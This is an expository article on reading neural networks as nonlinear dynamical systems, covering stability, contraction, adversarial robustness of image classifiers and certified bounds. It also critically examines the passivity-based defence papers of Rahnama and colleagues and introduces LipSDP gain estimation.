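# Neural networks as nonlinear dynamical systems: stability, convergence and sensitivity to perturbations

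## How a neural network can be read as a dynamical system, and what stability then means

A dynamical system consists of a state, usually a vector of numbers, and a rule for how the state changes over time. The rule may be a differential equation, which changes the state continuously, or a map, which updates it once per step. Researchers in control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with steering such systems, have long studied whether a system settles down and how far a disturbance spreads through it. Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who defended his thesis on the stability of motion in 1892.

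An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Each layer of the network turns one vector of activations into the next, so the activations can be read as the state of a dynamical system and the layers as the rule that updates it. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) traces the link with control back to the 1980s, when researchers noticed that backpropagation, the main training technique, is closely related to optimal control. The more recent interest also has a practical cause. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network misclassify it, and *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) treats this as a failure of stability.

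### A residual layer as one step of time

The likeness to a dynamical system is closest in the residual network, or ResNet. A residual layer takes the state z and returns z + f(z), where f is a small network with its own weights. The forward Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation dz/dt = F(z) on a computer, moves from z to z + hF(z), where h is the step size. With f = hF, the two formulas are the same, although ResNets were originally designed to keep training signals from dying out in very deep networks. A neural ODE replaces the layers with a differential equation: its hidden state follows an equation with a learned right-hand side, and a numerical solver computes the output.

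How far the correspondence can be trusted is a separate matter. For a fixed differential equation, the Euler error shrinks in proportion to the step size, and *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) proves this for a fairly general class of neural ODEs. But an ordinary ResNet takes steps of length 1, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations*, write it, and 1 is not obviously small. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers N and then bound the distance between the activations xₙ and the solution x(t) of a matching differential equation:

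‖xₙ − x(n/N)‖ ≤ C(e^L − 1) / (2NL)

Here L limits how much the right-hand side can change with the state, and C measures how fast the right-hand side changes along the trajectory, including from one layer to the next. The bound need not vanish as N grows, because C can grow with N. In one example from Sander and colleagues, the weights alternate between +1 and −1, and each layer adds the square of its weight, divided by N, so the network's output is 1. If a differential equation interpolates linearly between these weights, its weight passes through zero between layers and its solution ends at 1/3. The gap is 2/3 at every depth. A different interpolation would close this gap, since every layer adds the same amount, but Sander and colleagues give another example where that interpolation fails too. They also show a 300-layer ResNet whose trajectories cross, which the solutions of a neural ODE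 cannot do.

Their positive result covers networks with linear layers. If the initial loss is small and the weights of neighbouring layers initially differ by order 1/N, gradient descent keeps the difference at that order, and the network approaches a neural ODE as N grows. For nonlinear networks, they give only a heuristic argument for a similar conclusion.

An Euler step that is too long can destroy stability. The equation dx/dt = −x sends every state to zero. Its Euler step with step size h is x → (1 − h)x, which shrinks distances for h between 0 and 2 but doubles them at h = 3. Ehrhardt and colleagues give an example where every positive step size causes instability. A frictionless oscillator conserves its energy exactly, but each Euler step multiplies that energy by 1 + h², so with h = 0.1 the energy grows by a factor of 2.7 in a hundred steps. A stability proof for a differential equation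 therefore applies to a network of layers only if it also accounts for the step size.

### Three clocks

Time in a neural network can mean three different things, and a result about one rarely applies to another.

When depth is treated as time, the state is the vector of activations and each layer is one time step. Because the number of layers is finite, a classical theorem about behavior as time goes to infinity may not constrain the activations at the last layer of a fifty-layer network.

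In a network that applies the same layer repeatedly until the activations stop changing, each iteration during inference is one time step of the dynamical system. Hopfield networks, a model of associative memory from 1982, work this way. So do equilibrium networks, also called deep equilibrium models, whose output comes from the fixed point of one repeated layer. The computation can run until it converges, so theorems about the limit apply directly to the output.

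Training can also be read as a dynamical system, whose state is the vector of weights w. Each update replaces w with w − τ∇ℒ(w), where ℒ is the loss and τ the learning rate. This is an Euler step of length τ for the equation dw/dt = −∇ℒ(w). Convergence here means that training settles, but the trained network may still be sensitive to changes in its input. Sander and colleagues use both depth and training time as time variables, and prove that the weights vary smoothly along depth at every moment of training.

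### Equilibria, basins, gain and contraction

An equilibrium, or fixed point, of the dynamics dx/dt = F(x) is a state x̄ with F(x̄) = 0, so a trajectory that starts there stays there. For a residual layer the condition is f(x̄) = 0. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within distance δ of x̄ stays within distance ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to it.

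A common test for stability uses the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F. If all its eigenvalues at an equilibrium x̄ have negative real parts, x̄ is asymptotically stable. The test does not guarantee stability at states that are not equilibria.

These definitions are weaker than the word "stable" suggests, because they require only that some δ exist, however small. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) notes that Lyapunov stability cannot determine how large a shock an ecosystem can survive, and that this requires knowing the size of the basin and the distance from the current state to its edge. *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) makes the more general point that stability at an equilibrium ensures little more than that the basin has some size.

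A Lyapunov function can do better, because it works over a region. It is a function V that is zero at x̄, positive elsewhere in the region, and never increasing along a trajectory:

⟨∇V(x), F(x)⟩ ≤ 0

If a trajectory starts where V is at most c, V can then never rise above c along it. If the set where V ≤ c lies wholly inside the region, it is forward invariant, which means that trajectories may enter it but cannot leave. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at x̄, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. This method doesn't require solving the differential equation, but there is no general recipe for finding V. The inequality also has to hold at every state in the region, so checking it at a million sampled states provides evidence but not a proof.

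Gain needs no equilibrium at all. The gain, or Lipschitz constant, of a map Φ is the largest ratio ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of inputs under consideration. A map with a gain of at most 1 is non-expansive. The corresponding notion for a differential equation comes from following two trajectories x and y at once. The squared distance between them changes at the rate 2⟨F(y) − F(x), y − x⟩. Suppose that for some number ν and every pair of states

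⟨F(y) − F(x), y − x⟩ ≤ ν‖y − x‖²

Then the distance between two trajectories after time t is at most e^(νt) times their initial distance. The flow is non-expansive when ν ≤ 0. When ν < 0 it is also contracting, so any two trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) reports that for a contracting flow, the discrete Euler step also contracts at some step size. Whether the layers of a given network use a step that short has to be checked.

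Ehrhardt and colleagues show that a contracting system has exactly one equilibrium, and that every trajectory converges to it. This makes contraction awkward for classifying inputs by where their trajectories end up. Even a finite stack of contracting layers brings the representations of a cat image and a dog image closer together at the same guaranteed rate as those of a cat image and a slightly altered copy.

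### Two ways in which an input enters

A network's input can be the starting state of a dynamical system. In the standard account of a Hopfield network, described in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026), a memory is a stable state, a corrupted cue is the starting state, and recall is the trajectory from the cue to the memory. Neural ODEs and ResNets also take their input as the starting state. If the class is read from the final state, and the system runs long enough for trajectories to settle, each class needs at least one equilibrium of its own. The basin of attraction that contains the input then determines its class.

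The input can also be a constant drive u in an equation dx/dt = F(x, u), as in equilibrium networks. It acts for the whole run, and each value of u has its own equilibria. Having a single equilibrium for each u is an advantage here, because the answer is read from the equilibrium's location and the starting state is used only to compute it.

Stability against a changed starting state puts no bound on the effect of a changed drive. Take dx/dt = −0.01x + u. For every u the system converges to 100u from any starting point, and after 1,000 units of time less than 0.005% of an initial difference remains. Yet a change of 1 in the drive moves the equilibrium by 100. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (2021) gives the general form of this for contracting systems. Let c be the rate of contraction and let ℓ be the gain from u to F. If x̄ is the equilibrium under a constant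 drive ū, then

‖x(t) − x̄‖ ≤ e^(−ct) ‖x(0) − x̄‖ + (ℓ/c)(1 − e^(−ct)) · max‖u − ū‖

The influence of the initial condition dies out, while the influence of the input builds up to ℓ/c times the input's size, a factor of 100 in the example. Control theorists therefore treat the two influences separately. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (2023) defines contraction in terms of initial conditions and the Lipschitz property in terms of input sequences. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) likewise measures robustness by comparing the outputs for two different constant inputs.

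The input u can always be made part of the starting state by adding it as an extra coordinate with du/dt = 0. The distinction between input and starting state still matters, because a disturbance of u never fades in the enlarged system. None of that system's equilibria is therefore asymptotically stable, and the stability theorems used for the original system no longer apply.

Changing the input can even remove an equilibrium. Betteti, Bullo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks* that adding a constant input to the classic Hopfield equation distorts the network's energy, which is its Lyapunov function. If the input is a mixture of several memories, the network may no longer be able to retrieve any of them. A time-varying input is worse because the energy may then increase. In their own model, the input sets a separate weight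 for each memory. A memory is an equilibrium only if its weight exceeds 1, and when several are equilibria at once, each is stable only if its weight exceeds a somewhat higher threshold. If all the weights are below 1, the state converges to the origin, which they call the confusion state.

### Two stable equilibria and the boundary between them

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ can be solved by hand and shows that a system can have an unstable equilibrium and a limit that depends on where it starts. Its equilibria are −1, 0 and +1. The derivative of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², equals −2 at ±1 and +1 at 0, so ±1 are asymptotically stable and 0 is unstable. The function V(x) = (x² − 1)²/4 never increases along a trajectory, since its rate of change is −(x − x³)². Every positive starting state converges to +1 and every negative one to −1.

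Read the equation as a neural ODE that sorts numbers by sign. The input is the starting state x₀ and the output is the state at time T. Substituting y = 1/x² turns the equation into the linear one dy/dt = 2 − 2y, and its solution gives

x(T) = x₀e^T / √(1 + x₀²(e^(2T) − 1))

The sensitivity of the output to the input is the derivative

dx(T)/dx₀ = e^T / (1 + x₀²(e^(2T) − 1))^(3/2)

At T = 5, this is about 148 for x₀ = 0 and about 0.00036 for x₀ = 0.5, so the same stable system can magnify a tiny disturbance more than a hundredfold or shrink it to almost nothing, depending on the starting point.

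The inputs 0.05 and −0.05 differ by only 0.1, but by T = 5 they have reached 0.991 and −0.991, close to opposite stable equilibria. The pull towards ±1 that makes these equilibria stable has turned a small difference into a large one. How large a change an input can undergo without switching equilibria depends on its distance from 0, the boundary between the basins. An input of 0.5 stays in its basin under any change smaller than 0.5, but for an input of 0.05 the limit is 0.05. Running the system for longer does not help, because the outputs move closer to ±1 while the boundary stays at 0.

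The step size also matters here, because it can give the network different basins of attraction from those of the differential equation. A residual layer with a step of length 1 computes 2x − x³. It sends 1.5 to −0.375, and further layers of the same kind leave the state close to −1, whereas the differential equation takes 1.5 to +1.

Adding a drive u gives dx/dt = x − x³ + u. A small u moves each stable equilibrium by about u/2. Once u exceeds 2/(3√3), roughly 0.385, the negative stable equilibrium disappears. With u = 0.5, a state resting at −1 moves to the only remaining equilibrium, near 1.19. Without the drive, that state would have recovered from any single displacement smaller than 1.

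### Attacks and measures of robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, limited in size, that an attacker chooses to make the network err. Its size can be measured by the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean length, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image by ε gives a perturbation of size ε in the ℓ∞ norm but 28ε in the ℓ2 norm. A robustness figure therefore means little without the norm and the radius, which is the largest perturbation size allowed.

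Most attacks work by increasing the loss, the quantity that training is meant to lower. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the ℓ2 version that Ehrhardt and colleagues describe, the attacker scales the gradient to length 1, takes a step of fixed size along it, and moves the perturbation back into the ball of radius ε if it has left. They ran 100 such iterations on each of 1,000 Fashion MNIST clothing images. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks that need little tuning by the user, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest point at which the class changes, and one is a random search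 that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation, since a better attack might cause more errors. How loose the bound is depends on the attack, and it can be very loose if the network has obfuscated gradients, which hinder gradient-based attacks without making the network robust. Randomness in the forward pass, a non-differentiable step or a saturated output can produce them. The cubic equation is an example of saturation. At T = 10 the derivative at x₀ = 0.5 is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, small enough to be lost to rounding error, but the decision boundary is still at 0. One warning sign of obfuscated gradients is that a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one, because access to the gradient should only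 help an attack.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy. It is the share of test inputs proven to be classified correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 images survive an attack at a given radius, and that a proof covers 450 of them at the same radius and in the same norm. The true worst-case accuracy is then between 45% and 70%. The other 250 surviving images may be robust, or a better attack may cause the network to misclassify some of them.

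### The margin certificate

The simplest such proof uses only the gain. A classifier Φ gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. Let m be the margin at the input x, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, and let L be the gain of Φ in the ℓ2 norm. Then no perturbation of x with ℓ2 norm below m/(2L) changes the predicted class.

The proof takes a few lines. Let y be an input with ‖x − y‖ < m/(2L). The whole vector of scores moves by at most L‖x − y‖, which is less than m/2, and no single score can move further than the whole vector. The winning score therefore falls by less than m/2, and every rival rises by less than m/2. Since the gap was at least m, the winner stays ahead. (In the ℓ2 norm one can sharpen the radius to m/(√2·L), because the difference of two scores moves by at most √2 times as much as the vector. Ehrhardt and colleagues use the simpler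 form.)

If a network with gain 2 gives an image the scores 3.1, 1.9 and 0.4, the margin between the top two scores is 1.2 and the certified radius is 1.2/4 = 0.3. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, this radius covers every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.3/28, or about 0.011 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than three grey levels out of 255.

The radius depends only on the ratio of margin to gain. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. A small gain therefore does not guarantee a large radius, since a network that shrinks everything, including the differences between classes, has tiny margins too. For a deep network, the simplest way to bound the gain L is to multiply the gains of the layers. This upper bound is valid but often much too high. Ten layers with gain 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if the true gain is far smaller.

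Even the exact gain can give a poor certificate, as the cubic equation shows. Let the two class scores be x(T) and −x(T), with T = 5. The gain over all inputs is √2 × 148.4, or about 210, because the map from x₀ to x(T) is steepest at x₀ = 0. At x₀ = 0.5 the margin is almost exactly 2, so the certified radius is 2/420, or less than 0.005. The true distance to the boundary is 0.5, about 100 times the certified radius. The certificate is correct, but its radius is this small because it uses the slope at 0, while the map is much flatter around 0.5.

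A bound on the gain that holds only near the input certifies a much larger radius. Between 0.25 and 0.75 the gain is about 0.004, so m/(2L) is more than 200. Because the bound holds only inside this interval, it certifies only perturbations that stay there, which gives a radius of 0.25 around the input 0.5. The best choice of interval certifies a radius of about 0.47, compared with the true radius of 0.5. However, this method needs a separate bound around each input, whereas one global bound covers them all.

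## Training each layer to a passivity condition: the work of Rahnama and colleagues

Multiplying the gains of the layers often gives a very loose bound on the gain of a network. Arash Rahnama, Andre Nguyen and Edward Raff of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tried to do better with passivity, a property that control engineers use to reason about systems built from many parts. They aimed to make each layer satisfy its own condition during training and to use a second condition to extend the guarantee to the whole network. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff, 2019) gives the proofs and experiments. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2020) presented the work under the same title at the computer vision conference CVPR, and their abstract still describes the bounds as "empirically tight".

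The experiments show a moderate gain in robustness. The theory does not explain the gain, because the trained networks lack the property that the theorems assume.

### Passivity and its cone

A resistor is passive because the product of its voltage and current is never negative, so it can absorb energy but not supply it. Dissipativity generalizes this idea. A system is dissipative if its stored energy never rises faster than a chosen function of its input and output, called the supply rate.

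Rahnama and colleagues apply the idea to differences. Let two inputs to a layer differ by Δu and the corresponding outputs by Δy. The layer is incrementally passive with parameters δ and ν if every pair of inputs satisfies

⟨Δu, Δy⟩ − δ‖Δy‖² − ν‖Δu‖² ≥ 0

A positive δ limits the size of the output change. Since ⟨Δu, Δy⟩ is at most ‖Δu‖‖Δy‖, the condition with δ > 0 and ν ≥ 0 gives ‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δu‖/δ, a gain of at most 1/δ. A positive ν forces the output change to have a positive component in the direction of the input change. When both are positive, the cosine of the angle between Δu and Δy must be at least 2√(δν). A cosine cannot exceed 1, hence the additional requirement that δν be at most 0.25.

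The condition also has a geometric form. For scalar Δu and Δy, the ratio Δy/Δu must lie between two slopes a and b, where δ = 1/(a + b) and ν = ab/(a + b), so the permitted pairs fill a cone between two lines. For vectors, Δy must lie within distance ½(b − a)‖Δu‖ of ½(a + b)Δu.

The parameters used in the experiments make this cone extremely narrow. One network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has overall values of δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28. The cone's slopes are then 0.530 and 0.594, and the directions of an input change and the resulting output change can differ by at most about 3 degrees. A network that satisfied this condition would do little more than multiply its input by 0.56.

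This use of control theory involves little dynamics. Rahnama and colleagues treat the weights as the state and training as time, but they analyse only the map from input to output with the weights held fixed. Such a map stores no energy, so the passivity condition reduces to the inequality above. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) instead studies a system whose state evolves from step to step. Its definition of dissipativity includes a forward invariance condition and a performance condition, on bounded sets that verification software can check.

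In an earlier workshop paper, *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*, Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019) used only the ν term. They considered an attacker who must add the same number to every coordinate of the input, and acknowledged that this is a weak adversary. Training pushes the sum of each layer's weights above a threshold. In regression experiments with 2, 6 and 12 hidden layers, no output change exceeded their upper bound. But that bound cannot follow from the condition on the layers. With δ = 0, the passivity condition implies ‖Δy‖ ≥ ν‖Δu‖, which is a lower bound on the output change. A layer that multiplies its input by 1,000 easily satisfies the condition, and three such layers in a row enlarge a change a billionfold, yet the paper's upper bound does not grow with the weights. The later paper adds the δ term, which does provide an upper bound.

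### The limit on each layer

Checking the inequality for every pair of inputs during training would be impractical. Rahnama and colleagues replace it with a limit on the spectral norm ‖W‖ of the layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Their theorem is that a layer is passive with parameters δ > 0 and ν if

‖W‖ ≤ 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ

For δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27, the limit is 1.83. The activation function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant between 0 and 1, so it never enlarges the difference between two inputs. A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, so the same limit applies to it. During training, Rahnama and colleagues estimate each norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most.

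The theorem is false. A simple counterexample is a layer with W = −0.5 I, where I is the identity matrix. The norm of W is 0.5, well under any limit in the experiments. But the layer reverses the sign of every change, so ⟨Δu, Δy⟩ is negative and the passivity inequality fails for all positive δ and ν. With δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, its left side is about −‖Δu‖² where the activation function has slope 1. The layer is nonetheless harmless, since it at least halves every perturbation.

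The proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. To show that a layer is passive, it must show that the left side of the condition is at least zero, but it replaces the left side with a larger quantity and requires only that quantity to be at least zero. Every passive layer passes this test, but so do many layers that are not passive. The algebra also gives a limit on the square of the norm, which the theorem states as a limit on the norm itself. Taking the square root would give a limit of 1.35 for δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27.

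A positive ν is impossible in any case for a layer with fewer outputs than inputs. The weight matrix of such a layer sends some nonzero Δu to zero. The output then does not change at all, and the left side of the passivity condition equals −ν‖Δu‖². The MNIST network takes 784 pixels through layers of 50, 20 and 10 units, so none of its layers can be passive with the positive ν that Rahnama and colleagues assign to it. (The inner product of Δu and Δy requires vectors of equal length. The workshop paper pads the shorter one with zeros, which does not help here.)

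### Joining the layers

Passive layers in series do not always form a passive network. Three layers that each rotate a change in their input by 60 degrees are all passive for small enough positive δ and ν, but together they reverse the change. A guarantee for the network therefore requires some surplus passivity in the layers.

For three layers with parameters δ₁, ν₁ up to δ₃, ν₃, the theorem uses the matrix

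| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν₁ − ν | −½ | 0 | ½ |
| −½ | δ₁ + ν₂ | −½ | 0 |
| 0 | −½ | δ₂ + ν₃ | −½ |
| ½ | 0 | −½ | δ₃ − δ |

If this matrix is quasi-dominant, the network is passive with parameters δ and ν. A matrix is quasi-dominant if its columns can be multiplied by positive numbers so that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix that meets this condition strictly is positive definite, meaning vᵀMv is positive for every nonzero vector v. This part of the argument is sound for layers of equal width. Adding up the layers' passivity inequalities and applying the matrix condition gives the inequality for the whole network.

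However, the parameters in the paper don't meet the condition. Rahnama and colleagues reduce it to a few simple rules, such as ν < ν₁, δ < δ₃ and δ₁ + ν₂ > 1, which leave out the entries of ½ in the corners. In their worked example, the matrix has 0.03 and 0.08 at the two ends of the diagonal, and they call it positive definite. For v = (1, 0, 0, −1), vᵀMv is 0.03 + 0.08 − 1 = −0.89, so the matrix is not positive definite and hence not strictly quasi-dominant. For the network with δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the two end entries are both 0.01, which puts the matrix even further from meeting the condition.

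### The bound and the measured changes

From the parameters of the whole network, Rahnama and colleagues derive a bound on how far an input perturbation of norm ε can move the output:

‖Δy‖² ≤ (1/δ² + 2ν/δ) ε²

They compare the bound with the mean output change under a PGD attack on the MNIST network and report no violations. With δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the factor in brackets is 1.89, so at ε = 0.1 the output should change by at most √1.89 × 0.1, or about 0.138. Their table gives 0.435, which is √(1.89 × 0.1), so they evidently used ε instead of ε² under the square root. The measured change is 0.244, well above the correct bound.

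| ε | Mean measured change | Bound in the 2019 table | Bound from the formula | Product of the layer limits times ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.435 | 0.138 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.275 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.413 | 1.84 |

The same is true of the other two pairs of parameters in the table, so all nine measured means exceed the formula's bound. For each mean, at least one image must have violated the bound. The networks are therefore not passive with the parameters used to label them.

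The error also explains why the bounds appear tight. Rahnama and colleagues observe that the measured changes approach the bounds as ε grows. The measured change grows in proportion to ε, while the miscalculated bound grows only with the square root of ε, so the measured change must eventually exceed the bound. If the trend in the first row of parameters continued, this would happen at an ε of about 0.31, just beyond the last value in the table.

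A weaker guarantee still holds. The leaky ReLU has a gain of at most 1, so the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the gain of the network. The limit on the spectral norm is 1.83 for each of the three layers. If the trained weights stay within these limits, the gain is at most 1.83³, or about 6.1, and the measured changes are well below that. This bound does not require passivity. Combined with the margin between the class scores, it would also certify individual images, though Rahnama and colleagues report no certified accuracy. Tighter bounds on the gain require analysing several layers together.

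Training with the limits reduced sensitivity. At ε = 0.1, the output of an unregularized network moved by 1.233 on average, about five times as far as the output of a network trained with the limits. This difference alone doesn't establish robustness, since the margins may have shrunk as well.

### First and last layers, depth and skip connections

Rahnama and colleagues draw three conclusions about architecture from their theorems. One is their claim that the first and last layers matter most, because δ and ν appear only in the corners of the matrix, next to ν₁ and the last layer's δ. But the norm of the first layer cannot have this special role. If we double the weights and biases of the first layer and halve the weights of the second, the network still computes the same function, because multiplying the input of a leaky ReLU by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.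 The network is therefore exactly as easy to attack as before, although the norm of its first layer has doubled.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, agree with the rescaling argument. Three versions of the five-layer network AlexNet had limits of 3.14, 2.81 and 1.80 on the last layer, but the product of all five limits was about 22 in each version. Under PGD at ε = 0.4, their accuracies were 52.0%, 52.3% and 52.2%. Three networks are a small sample, but one would expect this result if the product mattered more than its distribution over the layers.

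The second claim is that an attack's success does not depend on depth in networks without skip connections. It rests on the bound above, which does not include the number of layers. Without that bound, the remaining guarantee is the product of the per-layer limits, and it weakens as layers are added. With a limit of 1.83 per layer, the product is about 6 for three layers and more than 400 for ten.

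The third concerns residual networks. Rahnama and colleagues argue that a skip connection makes a block less robust because it carries the perturbation directly to the output, and that the layers inside such a block need stricter conditions. This is reasonable if only the gain of the learned part f is known, because the bound on the gain of z + f(z) is then 1 plus the gain of f, which is never below 1. But a skip connection doesn't always make a block less robust. If f(z) = −0.5z, the block has a gain of 0.5, the same as f alone.

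### Accuracy under attack

The main evidence for the training method is the accuracy of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 PGD attack with 100 iterations. Rahnama and colleagues highlight accuracies of at least 73% at ε = 0.1 and at least 63% at ε = 0.4. These figures come from networks that combine the norm limits with adversarial training, which means training on images that the attack has already perturbed. The baseline with the same adversarial training does well too:

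| Training | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.0% | 36.7% |
| Norm limits (δ = 0.90, ν = 0.27) | 73.1% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training | 74.1% | 57.3% |
| Both | 73.7% | 64.3% |

At the smaller radius there is essentially nothing to gain. At the larger one, the norm limits add about 14 percentage points on their own and 7 on top of adversarial training. Rahnama and colleagues also compare their 73% with the 62% they cite for an earlier defence by Farnia and colleagues. Since their undefended network already reaches 73% at this radius, their defence can't explain the difference.

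These are small perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.4, spread evenly over them, changes each by about 0.007 where the full brightness range is 1, or about two grey levels out of 255.

Using the same limit for every layer works almost as well as choosing δ and ν for each layer. With a limit of 2.0 throughout, AlexNet reached 71.7% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 50.0% at ε = 0.4, against 72.2% and 52.3% for the best network with separate limits in that comparison. A uniform limit of 1.0 was much too strict and left only 44% accuracy on unperturbed images. Being able to loosen the limits evidently matters, but the case for setting them layer by layer is weaker, and Rahnama and colleagues chose some of their limits by cross-validation anyway.

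The results on the other data sets are weaker evidence. On MNIST, the network with δ = 0.89 kept 96.6% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 and 93.3% at ε = 0.3, while the best network with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, kept 92.7% and 90.1%. The gap does not widen as the attack gets stronger, so much of it may reflect a difference in accuracy without an attack. This may also be true of ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Under the one-step fast gradient attack, its accuracy was 0.61 with norm limits and 0.57 without them at ε = 0.1, and 0.38 and 0.34 at ε = 0.4. But on the house-number images of SVHN, the advantage of a residual network with norm limits grew under PGD, from 2 points at ε = 0.1 to between 5 and 6 at ε = 0.4.

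Some of the baselines are unusable. In the fast-gradient version of the CIFAR-10 comparison, the adversarially trained baseline scored 10.0% at every attack strength, the same as guessing among ten classes, so its training must have failed.

Rahnama and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In one setting, AlexNet kept 30% to 34% accuracy with norm limits and 26.5% without. On MNIST, one of the networks with limits did slightly worse than the baseline. The attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so when it fails on an image, the search probably stopped too early. Accuracies were far higher in a second setting, but there the weight on causing an error started at zero, which makes the attack very weak.

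Rahnama and colleagues ran no gradient-free attack, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. They also did not attack the hidden layers, although they expected the theory to cover such attacks. On ImageNet they report only the one-step attack. The CIFAR-10 results show no obvious sign of obfuscated gradients, since PGD does more damage than the one-step attack, as it should.

### A later version with a negative parameter

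Rahnama returned to the problem with other control theorists two years later. In *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity*, Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues (2022) write that "no certificate was presented" in the CVPR paper, and they supply one for each layer.

Aquino and colleagues assume that the slope of the activation function always lies between α and β, which are 0.1 and 1 for their leaky ReLU. This bound gives a quadratic inequality for each neuron. They combine these inequalities, using adjustable non-negative coefficients, into a linear matrix inequality, which requires a certain symmetric matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. If suitable coefficients exist, the layer provably satisfies the passivity condition. One block of the matrix is αβWᵀΛW − νI, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of coefficients. For the ordinary ReLU, α is zero,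 so this block has no negative eigenvalues only if ν ≤ 0. The same is true of the leaky ReLU whenever W maps some nonzero vector to zero. The certificate therefore excludes the positive ν that the earlier networks were supposed to have.

Aquino and colleagues allow ν to be negative, which lets a layer reverse a change as long as it doesn't enlarge it too much. Solving the matrix inequality at every training step would be slow, so they derive a sufficient limit on the spectral norm. With m = (α + β)/2, p = αβ and s the smallest factor by which W stretches a vector, the limit is

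‖W‖ ≤ (1/|m|) · [1 − (δ + ½)(1 − |p|s²)/(δ − ν)]

together with |p|s² ≤ 1. For ν = −2, δ = 0.4 and s = 0, a leaky ReLU layer may have a norm of up to 1.14. The layer with weights −0.5 I passes this test too, but now it also satisfies the condition that the test is meant to guarantee.

In their experiments, Rahnama and colleagues set ν = −2 and δ = 0.4 for the whole network. Their formula then gives cone slopes of −1.31 and 3.81, but they report −0.215 and 0.465. The guaranteed bound on the gain is therefore 3.81, much weaker than the printed slopes would give. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their networks kept more accuracy under the fast gradient and PGD attacks than undefended networks or networks with weight decay, especially at higher attack strengths. They tried no other attacks and computed no certified accuracy. They concede that their method assumes some margin between the classes, which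 not every data set has.

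## Bounding the gain of a trained network with semidefinite programming

Aquino and colleagues use slope inequalities to certify one layer at a time. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses the same inequalities to bound the gain of a whole network at once. Its method, LipSDP, comes from robust control, where engineers replace a component that is hard to analyse with inequalities that its inputs and outputs must satisfy. Whatever follows from the inequalities also holds for the component. LipSDP takes a trained network and, without changing its weights, returns an upper bound on its gain in the ℓ2 norm over all inputs.

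Computing the exact gain is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network, and LipSDP computes an upper bound instead. The product of the layers' norms is also an upper bound, so the value of LipSDP depends on how much lower its bound is and how much computation it takes.

### From slopes to a matrix inequality

The ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input of a ReLU neuron changes by Δv, its output changes by Δz = sΔv, where the slope s lies between 0 and 1. It follows that

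Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0

because the left side equals s(1 − s)Δv². The sigmoid and tanh activations satisfy the same inequality, and there is a similar one for any activation whose slopes lie in a known interval.

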